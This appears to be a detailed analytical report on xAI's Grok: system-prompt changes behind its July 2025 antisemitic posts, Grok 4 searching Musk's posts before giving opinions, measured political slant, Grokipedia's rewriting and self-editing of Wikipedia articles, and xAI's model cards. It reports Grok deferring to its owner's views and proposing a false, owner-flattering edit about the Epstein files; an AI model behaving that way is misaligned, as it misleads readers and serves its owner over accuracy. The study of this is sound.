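| 9–11 | xAI releases Grok 4, and Willison finds the permission in its prompt |
| 11–13 | A new prompt for the X bot warns against blindly trusting mainstream media; the permission is back, with a demand for "empirical evidence" |
| 15 | xAI restores an earlier prompt that contains the permission, and tells Grok 4 not to adopt Musk's views |

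The dates of the last two steps are uncertain. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply"* reports that the permission was in the prompt xAI published after its apology. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* dates its return to 15 July. MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* also reports that it was in the mid-July text, but BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* says the same round of changes removed it. These articles may describe different files, since xAI had separate prompts for its chat assistant and for the bot on X.

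The new version contained one improvement. July's first version instructed Grok to assume bias in the media, and the new one extended this to "media and X users", a sensible precaution because Grok had just copied its tone from X.

### What the New York Times measured

The Hitler posts drew most of the attention, but smaller changes in ordinary political answers probably reached more people. In September 2025 the New York Times published an analysis of these changes. Its reporters used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research centre at the University of Chicago. They repeated the questions under the system prompts xAI had used on different dates, which the company had made public. WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that this produced thousands of answers.

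By 11 July, the changes had shifted Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had shifted left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted by FlowingData, a statistics blog.

Grok's answer on political violence, which had provoked Musk in June, was among those that changed. Under the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, citing a lack of "neutral statistics". Under the 6 July prompt, it answered that the left "has been associated with more violent incidents". xAI had obtained an answer closer to Musk's view without a corrected corpus, but the new answer was less accurate than the June answer he had called false.

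heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that the first update after the Hitler posts shifted Grok's answers significantly to the left, and that xAI reversed this within days. On 8 July Grok answered that the number of genders was "potentially infinite", but by 11 July it dismissed that idea as "subjective fluff" and answered that there were two. The later answer went against the general leftward movement on social issues. A general instruction to distrust the media or be politically incorrect evidently does not move answers on every subject in the same direction, and xAI would probably need topic-by-topic instructions to control them all.

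The Times also tested a business version of Grok that runs without these instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, and similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. Those two score somewhat left of centre on most questionnaires, so "neutral" depends on how the Times scored its questions. Still, the comparison suggests that the public Grok's rightward lean came largely from the prompt rather than the weights.

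### What this design can and cannot detect

The Times's method isolates one layer. Let S(w, p) be the average slant of the answers given by a model with weights w under prompt p, with higher numbers further to the right. If the reporters kept the model fixed and changed only the prompt from p₁ to p₂, they measured

S(w, p₂) − S(w, p₁).

This is the effect of the prompt on that model. A user who returned to Grok after a few months would experience a different quantity, because xAI might have changed the weights as well:

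S(w₂, p₂) − S(w₁, p₁) = [S(w₁, p₂) − S(w₁, p₁)] + [S(w₂, p₂) − S(w₁, p₂)].

The first bracket is the prompt's effect on the old model, and the second is the effect of retraining under the new prompt. A test that uses the same weights throughout cannot detect the second effect. To measure it, the reporters would have had to ask an old and a new model the same questions, with the same prompt or no prompt. The comparison with the business version comes closest, but it measures the slant of one set of weights at one time, so it cannot show whether that slant had changed.

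The comparison therefore depends on which model the Times queried, and The Decoder, heise and FlowingData do not name it. xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July, in the middle of the period. If the reporters used a single model, they isolated the effect of the prompts, but on some dates the answers came from a model the public wasn't using. If they switched models along with the prompts, part of the jump between 8 and 11 July could come from Grok 4's new weights. The Decoder writes that applying the old prompts effectively recreated older behaviour, which sounds more like a single model but doesn't confirm it.

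The recreation did not fully match the public bot. With the May prompt, it refused to answer the question about violence, which the public bot had answered in June with figures and sources. xAI may have edited the prompt in between, but the difference could also be due to web search, the surrounding thread or chance.

### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

Within two days of Grok 4's release, users discovered that it had looked up Elon Musk's views before answering a political question, although no known instruction required it to. The data scientist Jeremy Howard had asked it which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and requested a one-word answer. The app's reasoning trace, a log of the model's intermediate steps, showed the caption "Considering Elon Musk's views". Gizmodo's *Researchers Find Grok 4 Checking Elon Musk's Opinions Before Answering Sensitive Questions*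 reports that the model consulted 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages before it answered "Israel".

Willison (2025) reports in *Grok* that he got the same behaviour on his first attempt. The model searched X for Musk's posts on Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas and again answered "Israel". Other users found similar searches when they asked about abortion, the First Amendment and immigration, and Read adds the New York mayoral race. A question about the best type of mango did not trigger such a search.

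Willison then asked Grok for its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool. Grok readily gave him both, and neither mentioned Musk. His best guess was that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, so it looked up Musk's view when asked for its own opinion. Grok's response to a reworded question supports this guess. When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides, despite the one-word limit. For another user, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead of Musk's and answered "Palestine".

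The prompt may still have contributed. It told Grok to find sources representing "all parties/stakeholders" on controversial questions, and Read suggests that the model counted Musk as a stakeholder. Another trace, quoted in Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*, listed "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered" as the reason. A reasoning trace is imperfect evidence of what causes an answer, but Grok also searched for Musk's posts, and those searches are hard to dismiss.

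xAI confirmed Willison's guess in substance. On 13 July it added a comment to the prompt saying that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports. Two days later it explained that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and therefore looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. It added a line to the prompt requiring "independent analysis" in place of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

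Within one week, xAI described one political fault as independent of the model and another as a fault in the model, and it addressed both by editing the prompt. In the second case, xAI acknowledged in its comment that the edit could only suppress a tendency that training had left in the weights.

### Could the instructions alone have caused the July posts?

Several commentators doubted this explanation. Willison quotes the software developer Ian Bicking, who thought it "very credulous" to blame a system prompt update, because other companies' models cannot be pushed into Nazism by a small change of wording. Bicking argued that even if the prompt did unlock the behaviour, the fact that it could points to a looser approach to safety at xAI. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond.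 Bicking and Mahadevan can both be right, because prompts can have large effects, and training determines how large they are for a given instruction.

A second theory is that xAI had trained Grok on the "divisive facts" that Musk collected from X users in June. Read objects that retraining is expensive, but this is a weak objection, since a company can fine-tune a model in days and 17 days had passed since Musk's request. Fine-tuning on even a narrow set of examples can also change a model's behaviour broadly. But the worst posts began after a code update and stopped within a day, which is much easier to explain by instructions that xAI added and then removed. If fine-tuning alone had made the model extremist, some extremist answers would probably also have appeared without a system prompt, yet the business version that the Times tested gave ordinary answers. That evidence is only suggestive,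 because the business version may have used different weights.

Wyatt Walls, an experienced tester of language models, suggested that xAI had put Grok 4 on X before announcing it. According to Read, Walls pointed out that the bot had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein in the first person as if it were Musk, and that Grok 4 also turned out to consult Musk's opinions. The resemblance is striking, but an instruction to reply "just like a human" could also make a bot speak as someone else. Grok attributed the posts to "an earlier model iteration", but this is weak evidence because a chatbot cannot reliably identify which version of it is running.

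The most likely explanation is that the old instructions triggered the 8 July posts in a model whose training had already made it prone to such responses. xAI's ablations, the timing and the hostile threads all fit this explanation. It is also consistent with Bicking's point, and it doesn't depend on whether the model was Grok 3 or Grok 4.

xAI's 16-hour window cannot account for Grok's answers about Jewish executives, which Grok gave at the weekend, at least a day before the old lines returned. xAI may have put the published lines into use before it uploaded them, or, as The Verge suggested at the time, it may have made other changes that it never published. The problem was also older than the July update. In May, Grok had called itself "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The May prompt already discouraged deference to mainstream sources, so neither that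 answer nor the weekend ones can be confidently attributed to the model's weights.

### Detection, attribution and reversal

Users noticed the Hitler posts within hours. The general shift to the right was harder to establish. Users suspected it by 8 July, but measuring it required API access, a fixed set of questions and copies of the old prompts, and a newspaper published the results two months later. Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions came to light quickly because the app displayed them, but developers who used the API could not see the model's reasoning.

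It is harder to establish which instructions caused Grok's behaviour and who was responsible for them. The published prompts showed exact wording and, for one edit, the minute it appeared, but they did not include the lines that xAI blamed. The only direct evidence that those lines were responsible comes from xAI's own ablations. xAI also did not say who wrote the old instructions, who brought them back or who approved the new ones. Musk's role is partly known because he publicly promised changes and said that he had spent hours on the system prompt himself. In another case, Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Is Already Raging at Grok 4* quotes Musk's reply, "Will fix in the morning", and WBUR reports that the answer then changed to low fertility rates, one of his long-standing concerns. He probably had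 the answer changed, though neither account identifies the edit.

xAI could delete the old instructions quickly, but it could restore them just as easily, and the permission to be politically incorrect was back within about a week. The posts also continued to affect Grok's answers through web search. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web, found the MechaHitler meme and repeated it. Willison (2025) records that xAI then instructed Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and later had to add the words "even when asked".

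xAI describes its repository as containing the prompts for its chat assistant and its bot on X. Even complete prompts do not show which posts the surrounding code adds to a question, how the search system ranks its results, which checkpoint is running or what data xAI trained it on. If xAI did deliver the promised "fix to the underlying model", the most a reader of the repository could have seen was the removal of the comment announcing it.

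## Grokipedia as a rewritten reference work

Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok produces largely by revising Wikipedia, is the closest public equivalent to the rewriting that Musk promised in June 2025. Anyone can compare a revised article with the original.

### How Grok writes the articles

Musk announced the project in September 2025 in reply to David Sacks, an investor and ally of President Trump. Observador's *Elon Musk lança Grokipedia, plataforma criada com IA concorrente da Wikipédia* (2025) reproduces the post in which Sacks called Wikipedia "hopelessly biased" and complained that it had become a trusted source for training AI models.

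The same month, Musk told a technology conference that Grok would determine what on a page was "true, partially true or false, or missing", then remove the falsehoods, correct the half-truths and add context (Paoli, 2025, *Elon Musk's 'Grokipedia' cites Wikipedia as a source*). He had promised to do nearly the same to the training corpus. *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia* (Tuquero, 2025) reports that in late October he said his team had told Grok to go through the million most popular Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete", using whatever else was publicly available online. The detailed instructions are not public. The guidelines for reviewing corrections are not public either, according to *Musk declara guerra à Wikipédia e lança rival baseada em IA* (Espinosa Wang, 2026).

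Grokipedia went online on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 articles. Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded 99.8% of them within three days for their paper *What did Elon change?* (2025). The collection was about 12% the size of English Wikipedia, but the matching Wikipedia articles drew roughly 69% of that site's page views, so xAI had apparently chosen subjects by readership. About 56% of the articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia, whose licence allows reuse with attribution. The others had no notice, though some copied Wikipedia word for word, including a typing error in an article on an Indian power station. The two groups differ so much that Triedman and Mantzarlis suspect xAI used different prompts for them.

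By mid-January 2026 Grokipedia had more than six million articles, according to EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation. xAI had also released version 0.2. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, found that the average length of 1,394 articles on politicians fell from about 15,500 words to 6,500 in that version, so findings about the launch text may not hold for later versions.

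### Grok as its own editor

Readers can suggest changes to an article, but Grok decides whether to make them. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center of who made the suggestions. Grok's own suggestions rose sharply in December and came to make up more than three-quarters of the total. It accepted about two-thirds of them, compared with 70% of those from people. These rates don't suggest that Grok favours its own edits, but a model that both proposes and judges an edit can make the same mistake twice. On 31 January, a day after the release of Jeffrey Epstein files that mentioned Musk several times, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that the files had never mentioned him.

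In August, DiResta and Robertson (2026) reported in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that they could find no change to any Grokipedia article since 24 April. They had noticed suggested edits waiting for weeks, so they submitted a simple one, that SpaceX had gone public in June. It joined identical suggestions from other users in the queue. They then examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found no decisions from the previous three months. About 480 pages had archived copies from before and after 24 April, and none showed a change in the text.

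DiResta and Robertson also found signs of a mass rewrite on 14 March. It apparently broke the links between suggestions and the passages they referred to, and the log now lists many accepted edits as rejected. This happened to nine of ten accepted edits to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales, although the article seems to include them. Anyone using this log to trace a political change could easily draw the wrong conclusion, so copies that outsiders saved at the time are better evidence.

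ETV Bharat's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Gets A Newly Refreshed Design* (2026) reports that editing had resumed by the end of September, when xAI also redesigned the site. Mynet's *Grokipedia aylar sonra yeniden harekete geçti* describes a test by The Verge in which Grokipedia accepted a video game's release date. Grok had recently rechecked the sources for the articles on Barack Obama and Musk, but had last checked those for Honolulu about seven months earlier.

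### What Grok changed

To compare Grokipedia at launch with Wikipedia, Triedman and Mantzarlis cut the articles into overlapping passages of 250 tokens. They converted each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the embeddings were. A score of 1 means two passages are practically identical. Articles with the Wikipedia notice averaged 0.90, and those without it averaged 0.77.

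Grok changed articles on contested subjects more than others. Articles on Wikipedia's list of controversial topics had an average similarity of 0.73 to the originals, compared with 0.82 for the rest, and 93% of them lacked the notice, compared with 44% of all articles. In a random sample of 30,000, Grok made the largest changes to the articles that Wikipedia rates highest and to those on biography, politics, history and society. Articles on biology, technology and sport stayed closer to the originals.

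This pattern fits a political project better than a general search for errors, which would presumably have focused on Wikipedia's weakest articles. But xAI may simply have rewritten articles on the most prominent subjects more fully. The similarity score can also stay high when a small change in wording reverses a sentence's meaning.

Grok changed the sources as well:

| Measure at launch | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
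|---|---|---|
| Mainstream news outlets among the 100 most-cited sites | 40 | 29 |
| Academic sites among the 100 most-cited | 2 | 19 |
| Social networks and similar sites among the 100 most-cited | 5 | 9 |
| Citations to sources that Wikipedia's editors call "generally reliable" | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to sources they call "generally unreliable" | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles with at least one source they have blacklisted | 0.6% | 5.5% |

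The last three rows rely on the judgement of Wikipedia's editors, which Musk disputes. But Grokipedia also did worse on an independent set of reliability ratings, with 21.3% of its citations going to well-rated sites, compared with 27.4% of Wikipedia's. The ninefold rise in the last row is partly because Grokipedia cites about twice as many sources. Even so, it cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, but he and Mantzarlis published their data and code, so others can check the counts.

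Grokipedia also cited 1,050 shared conversations with Grok. In one, a user had asked the chatbot to "dig up some dirt" on the former Belgian prime minister Guy Verhofstadt. The reply ended with a warning that some of the material was speculative, but a claim from it appears in his Grokipedia entry. This is a small example of the circularity that critics of the June plan feared, in which a model's earlier output becomes a source for its corrections.

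Other sources disappeared or did not support the text. Tuquero found that the "Monday" entry was a 96% match with Wikipedia's but had none of its 22 references. Grok had added to the singer Feist's biography that her father died in May 2021, but it cited a music ranking from 2017.

### "Media bias in the United States"

Both encyclopedias have an article on media bias in the United States, the subject of Musk's original complaint about Grok. Triedman and Mantzarlis print the openings side by side. Wikipedia's starts with history, from the partisan newspapers of the 18th and 19th centuries to professional journalism and then the internet. It is not entirely neutral, since its statement that "the floodgates opened" to people without training has a regretful tone.

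Grokipedia's entry on media bias in the United States begins by defining it as "the empirically observed left-liberal slant" of major mainstream outlets. The next sentence attributes this slant to an ideological imbalance among journalists and says that it leads to selective use of facts and unfavourable portrayals of conservative views.

The new definition turns a disputed finding into the meaning of the term. It states that American media are biased, and in which direction, before the reader sees any evidence, and it leaves out conservative outlets. The explanation also assumes that journalists' views affect their coverage, which researchers would still have to show even if most journalists hold left-of-centre views. The main change is that Grok replaced a history of several kinds of bias with a thesis about one of them, and fact-checking each sentence would not catch this.

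### Measured slant

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) is the largest study of slant in American biographies. It uses a classifier, a model that estimates how likely a sentence's author is to support conservatives and how likely to support liberals. An article's lean is its average conservative probability minus its average liberal probability, and its shift is Grokipedia's lean minus Wikipedia's.

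In one example, Wikipedia and Grokipedia both report that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law banning abortion after a heartbeat is detected, but Grokipedia's sentence begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier puts the probability that a conservative wrote the sentence at almost zero for Wikipedia's version and almost one for Grokipedia's.

In February 2026, 89% of 572 Republican biographies were further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, by an average of 0.126. The 590 Democratic ones had an average shift of only 0.001. In November, Koch and Posztos compared the shift with the voting records of 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, on a scale from about −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and found roughly

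shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score.

A Republican at 0.5 therefore moves right by about 0.18, and a Democrat at −0.5 moves left by about 0.05. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia stretches the spectrum and doesn't favour a party. That describes the slope fairly, but the constant of 0.067 means that a politician with a perfectly centrist record also gets a more conservative-sounding biography, and that the shift turns left only for scores below about −0.3.

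They also looked for signs that the articles reflected Musk's interests. Articles about Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000 shifted by 0.172, compared with 0.156 in similar races without its money. The difference is well within the margin of error, but the groups had only 27 and 31 politicians, so the test could have detected only a large effect.

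The main difficulty is that the classifier cannot distinguish an author who supports a position from one who describes it, and DeWine really is a longstanding opponent of abortion. The analysis also doesn't show whether another company's model would write similar biographies. It therefore finds a slant in the text but doesn't show that xAI's instructions or Musk caused it.

Vlahos and colleagues had four models judge whether Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles on 1,394 government members from around the world were biased for or against their subjects. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased and 29.7% of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia tended to favour politicians from economically right-wing parties and to be more critical of socially liberal ones, whom Wikipedia favoured. All four models, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia, although Grok found the smallest difference.

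The judge models disagreed widely about how much bias there was. DeepSeek rated 86.9% of the articles neutral, and Claude only 25%. The prompt defined neutrality much as Wikipedia does, but removing the definition for a sample of 100 pairs left 86% of the ratings unchanged. Even without the definition, the ratings could still be biased towards Wikipedia's style, because such models were probably all trained on Wikipedia.

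Both studies place Grokipedia to the right of Wikipedia, but they differ on its treatment of the left. Koch and Posztos suspect that Grok writes about each politician as that politician's supporters would, which would also flatter liberals. The ratings that Vlahos and colleagues collected don't fit that explanation well, perhaps because most of the world's governments are outside the American party system.

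### Musk's case and his critics

Musk calls Wikipedia "Wokipedia" and an "extension of legacy media propaganda", and he promised that Grokipedia would contain nothing but the truth. Castanet's *Elon Musk launches Grokipedia to compete with online encyclopedia Wikipedia* reports that Grokipedia's entry on Wikipedia also alleges left-leaning bias. A 2024 report by the conservative Manhattan Institute, cited by Paoli, gives the complaint some support. It found that Wikipedia tended to mention prominent left-leaning American politicians with more positive sentiment than right-leaning ones. An earlier comparison of six article pairs, summarised by Vlahos and colleagues, found mostly left-leaning framing in both encyclopedias, with Grokipedia modestly to the right of Wikipedia. Wikipedia is therefore not a neutral baseline for measuring Grokipedia's bias.

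Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales predicted before the launch that Grokipedia would contain many errors, because language models were not good enough to write encyclopedia articles. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told Tuquero that "even Grokipedia needs Wikipedia to exist". Franziska Heine, the head of Wikimedia's German branch, said Grokipedia was full of prejudice and pointed to its articles on the Capitol riot and the supposed genocide of white South Africans. Ryan McGrady, who studies internet platforms at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, described the project to CJR as "a return to top-down knowledge".

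McGrady's objection would apply even if Grokipedia were more accurate. Wikipedia's editors argue in public and leave a history of every revision, so a reader who finds a slant can see how it arose and try to change it. Grokipedia's readers can only suggest changes, and for about five months nothing happened to their suggestions. DiResta and Robertson, who also criticize Grokipedia, consider many of its articles thorough and well structured. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, credits the site with finding obscure facts that Wikipedia lacks.

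### Has Grokipedia entered any model's training data?

Musk promised in a June 2025 post to retrain Grok on rewritten text, but he does not identify Grokipedia as that text in the launch posts that Observador and Castanet quote. In one, he describes it as an open-source collection of all knowledge and says he wants to put copies in orbit and on the Moon and Mars. Sacks had complained about Wikipedia's role in training, so replacing Wikipedia in training would be a natural motive for creating Grokipedia, but that is an inference.

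There is good evidence that chatbots use Grokipedia through retrieval. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis by the marketing-software company Ahrefs that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems, compared with about 25 million of Wikipedia. Most of the Grokipedia citations were in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. DiResta remarked on a Lawfare podcast that one AI system was treating a site written by another as a reputable source. These citations are not evidence about a chatbot's weights, and an operator could stop its chatbot from citing Grokipedia by excluding the site from search.

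None of the comparisons with Wikipedia shows that xAI or any other company has trained a model on Grokipedia, and Vlahos and colleagues mention this only as a possibility for future models. The text is available, though. Search engines index the site, and Triedman and Mantzarlis have published nearly all of the launch version as a dataset.

Grokipedia would be a small part of a modern training corpus. If all six million articles were as long as the politicians' biographies in version 0.2, they would total about 52 billion tokens, or half a percent of a ten-trillion-token corpus. Developers often repeat reference works during training, so Grokipedia's influence could be larger than that share suggests.

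Outsiders would have trouble detecting whether a model was trained on Grokipedia, because a model that knows what a Grokipedia article says may have learned it from Wikipedia. A better test would be to turn off web search and ask about claims that originated in Grokipedia, though the model could still have learned those from a website that copied them. xAI could check whether Grok was trained on Grokipedia by searching its training data.

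## What is known about the training of later Grok models

xAI has released a series of Grok models since Musk promised to retrain the chatbot on a corrected corpus. The best public evidence of how it trained them comes from two kinds of company document: model cards, which are short reports on a model's tests and safeguards, and the summaries of training content that EU law requires. In these documents, xAI describes a fairly ordinary mixture of web text, data from other companies and text written by its own models. It doesn't mention a corrected corpus, but its descriptions are too vague to rule one out.

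### Training data and rewards in the model cards

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although such reports are standard in the industry, as Nolan (2025) noted in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August and covers the training in one paragraph. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on public internet data, data that third parties produced for it, data from users or contractors, and "internally generated data". It removed duplicates and used classifiers to filter the text for quality and safety. In reinforcement learning, the rewards came from human feedback, from tasks with checkable answers and from another model's grades.

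Any of these steps could include a political correction. A rewritten news article would count as internally generated data, a quality classifier could give some newspapers low scores, and a grading model could give higher scores to answers that express distrust of the press. But most large developers could describe their training in nearly the same words, so the description would fit a company that made no political correction just as well.

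xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published in November, adds "targeted mid-training to improve specific knowledge and capabilities". In mid-training, a pretrained model continues to predict text, but from a smaller and more carefully chosen corpus. A company that had corrected only some of its text would probably use it here. Mid-training on 100 billion tokens takes about 1% of the computing needed to pretrain the same model on ten trillion. xAI doesn't say which knowledge it wanted to improve.

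xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, explains the rewards more fully. During training, a language model judges how severe an undesirable behaviour is, and xAI lowers the reward for answers that show it. xAI describes this as a way to reduce harmful tendencies such as deception and sycophancy. It could penalise a political slant in the same way, in either direction, but the card mentions no such use.

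SpaceX bought xAI, which now also calls itself SpaceXAI, in February 2026. SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5, from July, gives a pretraining cutoff of January 2026, about seven months after Musk's promise. No earlier card gives a cutoff, so this is the first to show that xAI was still adding pretraining data well after the promise and had an opportunity to keep it.

Grok 4.6 followed in August, and SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for it is the company's most detailed description of its methods. Grok 4.5 wrote many of the fine-tuning examples for its successor, and model-based checks removed problematic ones. Between pretraining and post-training, the company also used text that models had written about reasoning and advanced technical concepts. As in Musk's plan, one Grok model prepared text for the next. However, the subjects in the card are science, software engineering and office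 work, and it describes models producing new material rather than correcting the historical record.

| Model | Date of card | New information about training | Political test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | Four broad data sources; rewards from people, checkable answers and models | "Soft bias" of 0.36 |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | Little beyond the Grok 4 card | "Soft bias" of 0.79 with reasoning and 0.89 without |
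| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | Mid-training | None |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | A model judge lowers rewards for unwanted behaviour | None |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | Pretraining cutoff of January 2026 | "Epistemic bias" of 20.4% |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | Grok 4.5 writes fine-tuning examples | None |

### xAI's own tests of political bias

xAI defines soft bias as framing a factual answer more favourably towards one side. To measure it, the company asks the model pairs of mirrored questions. Its example in the Grok 4 card is whether conservatives are more violent than liberals, and then the reverse, which is close to the question behind Musk's "Major fail" post. Another model compares the two answers for differences in forcefulness, hedging, sentiment and moral language. It gives the pair 0 for no bias, 0.5 for some bias or 1 for significant bias, and xAI reports the average.

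Grok 4 scored 0.36 through the API, so the judge found at least some bias in 36% to 72% of the pairs. The share is 36% if every biased pair scored 1, and 72% if every one scored 0.5.

The score measures how uneven the answers are but doesn't show which side they favour. Let dᵢ be the difference in pair i, from −1 if the answers clearly favour the left to 1 if they clearly favour the right. For n pairs, the average lean L and xAI's score B are

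L = (d₁ + … + dₙ)/n and B = (|d₁| + … + |dₙ|)/n.

L can never be larger than B in either direction, so a low B rules out a strong overall lean on these questions. But B would stay the same if xAI retrained Grok until every left-leaning difference became an equally large right-leaning one. B can also be high when L is zero, if the model favours the left on some subjects and the right on others.

The test may also penalise accurate answers. If one side has committed more of the deadly attacks in some period, a good answer to a question about whether it did so should be a firm yes, and a good answer to the same question about the other side should be a firm no. xAI tells the judge to look for differences in sentiment, but the judge may not reliably distinguish those from differences in the facts.

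In the Grok 4 card, xAI writes that its primary safeguard against political bias is explicit instructions in the system prompt, and that these reduced the bias sharply. It doesn't report a bias score without the instructions. The reported score of 0.36 apparently includes their effect, so Grok 4 would have scored worse without them. Two months after Musk proposed correcting the corpus, xAI was still correcting political answers mainly through the prompt.

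xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports much worse scores only a month later. An average of 0.79 is possible only if the judge found significant bias in at least 58% of the pairs, and the 0.89 without reasoning requires at least 78%. xAI doesn't explain the increase and still writes that its safeguards greatly reduce such tendencies. It may have used different questions, or a system prompt without the instructions that had helped Grok 4.

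Microsoft's model catalogue entry, *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, lists "system prompt injections for honesty and political objectivity" among the methods used to align the model. This doesn't quite match xAI's model card, which states that the deployed prompt contains no explicit instruction to avoid deception. If the prompt included an instruction to be politically objective during the test, that instruction had little effect.

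xAI gave a good reason for testing political bias: Grok answers questions on X, so its biases could affect public debate. This applies most strongly to the models in its consumer products. Yet the cards for Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20, which xAI released in its consumer apps, contain no political test. The next one appears in the card for Grok 4.5, which the company had not yet added to those apps. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) also omits the test, a more understandable choice for a model intended for programming.

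The Grok 4.5 test is now called epistemic bias, and it also counts cases in which the model "expresses opinions where it should stay neutral". SpaceXAI calls the bias rate of 20.4% "contained". If this is the share of question pairs with any bias, the comparable figure for Grok 4 would be between 36% and 72%, and Grok 4.5 would be a clear improvement. But the company doesn't publish the questions or describe the judge, so the two tests may have little in common. The card gives rival models' scores for most of the coding tests but not for bias.

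Four weeks later, SpaceXAI left the test out of the card for Grok 4.6 without giving a reason. The Grok 4.5 result may not apply to the new model, because further training can change such behaviour. Grok 4.6 did slightly worse than Grok 4.5 on the two neighbouring tests that SpaceXAI kept. The rate of dishonesty under pressure rose from 0.67% to 1.90%, and the sycophancy score from 0.01% to 0.04%.

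All of these results are internal, so outsiders have to take them on trust. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI admitted that it had run an earlier safety test only on the English prompts, although it had presented the results as covering six languages. xAI deserves credit for reporting the error. Outsiders could hardly have found it without the test data, and they would have the same difficulty finding an error in the political scores.

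### The EU summaries of Grok 4.5's training data

The company has published two versions of its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5*. The first (xAI, 2026) is dated 8 July. The revised version (SpaceXAI, 2026) is dated 12 August and also covers Grok 4.6, which it describes as a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5.

Both versions put the text corpus at more than ten trillion tokens, the largest size category on the form, and list publicly available internet data as the primary source. The company also used licensed data, other private datasets, conversations with Grok, and pages its crawler collected between January 2024 and June 2026.

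The form asks for the most relevant domain names, but xAI names only X and otherwise lists categories, such as government resources, educational repositories and document-sharing sites. Neither version lists news media, which would have been the most useful category given Musk's complaints about the legacy media. The lists are only examples, however, and "general-interest sources" could easily include newspapers. A reader cannot tell whether xAI kept, reduced or removed the Reuters reporting that Grok had cited in June 2025.

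The two versions differ most in what they disclose about synthetic data, which is training text written by a model.

| Subject | 8 July 2026 | 12 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models that wrote the data | "Grok", without a version number, and other internal models | Grok 4.3 and other models |
| Purpose | "Targeted training objectives" | The same, including filling gaps where specialised data is scarce, with examples for reasoning, coding and safety |
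| Role of xAI's tutors | Not mentioned | They use xAI's models to produce conversations, and create data where nothing suitable exists |
| Social media posts | No platform named | X |

The tutors' instructions in early 2025 included a warning about "woke ideology". If they still worked under similar guidance, the conversations they produced with Grok's help could carry a slant into the next model, as could Grok 4.3's own habits. The summary doesn't include the subjects of these conversations or the instructions the tutors followed.

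The revision also shows that an omission from such a summary proves little. xAI had already finished the initial training of Grok 4.5 by the time of the first version, so if the added details about Grok 4.3 and the tutors concern that training, they were true in July too and the company left them out. Neither version mentions a corrected corpus, Grokipedia or the selection of sources by their politics, but the form has no headings for these topics.

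The summaries still contain more than xAI had disclosed voluntarily. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, part of an index of AI developers' openness, marks the item on web crawlers "Not disclosed" and gives xAI no point for identifying the user data in its training. The EU summary names the crawler and confirms that the training data includes Grok conversations, but doesn't give their share.

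### Musk's later statements about training data

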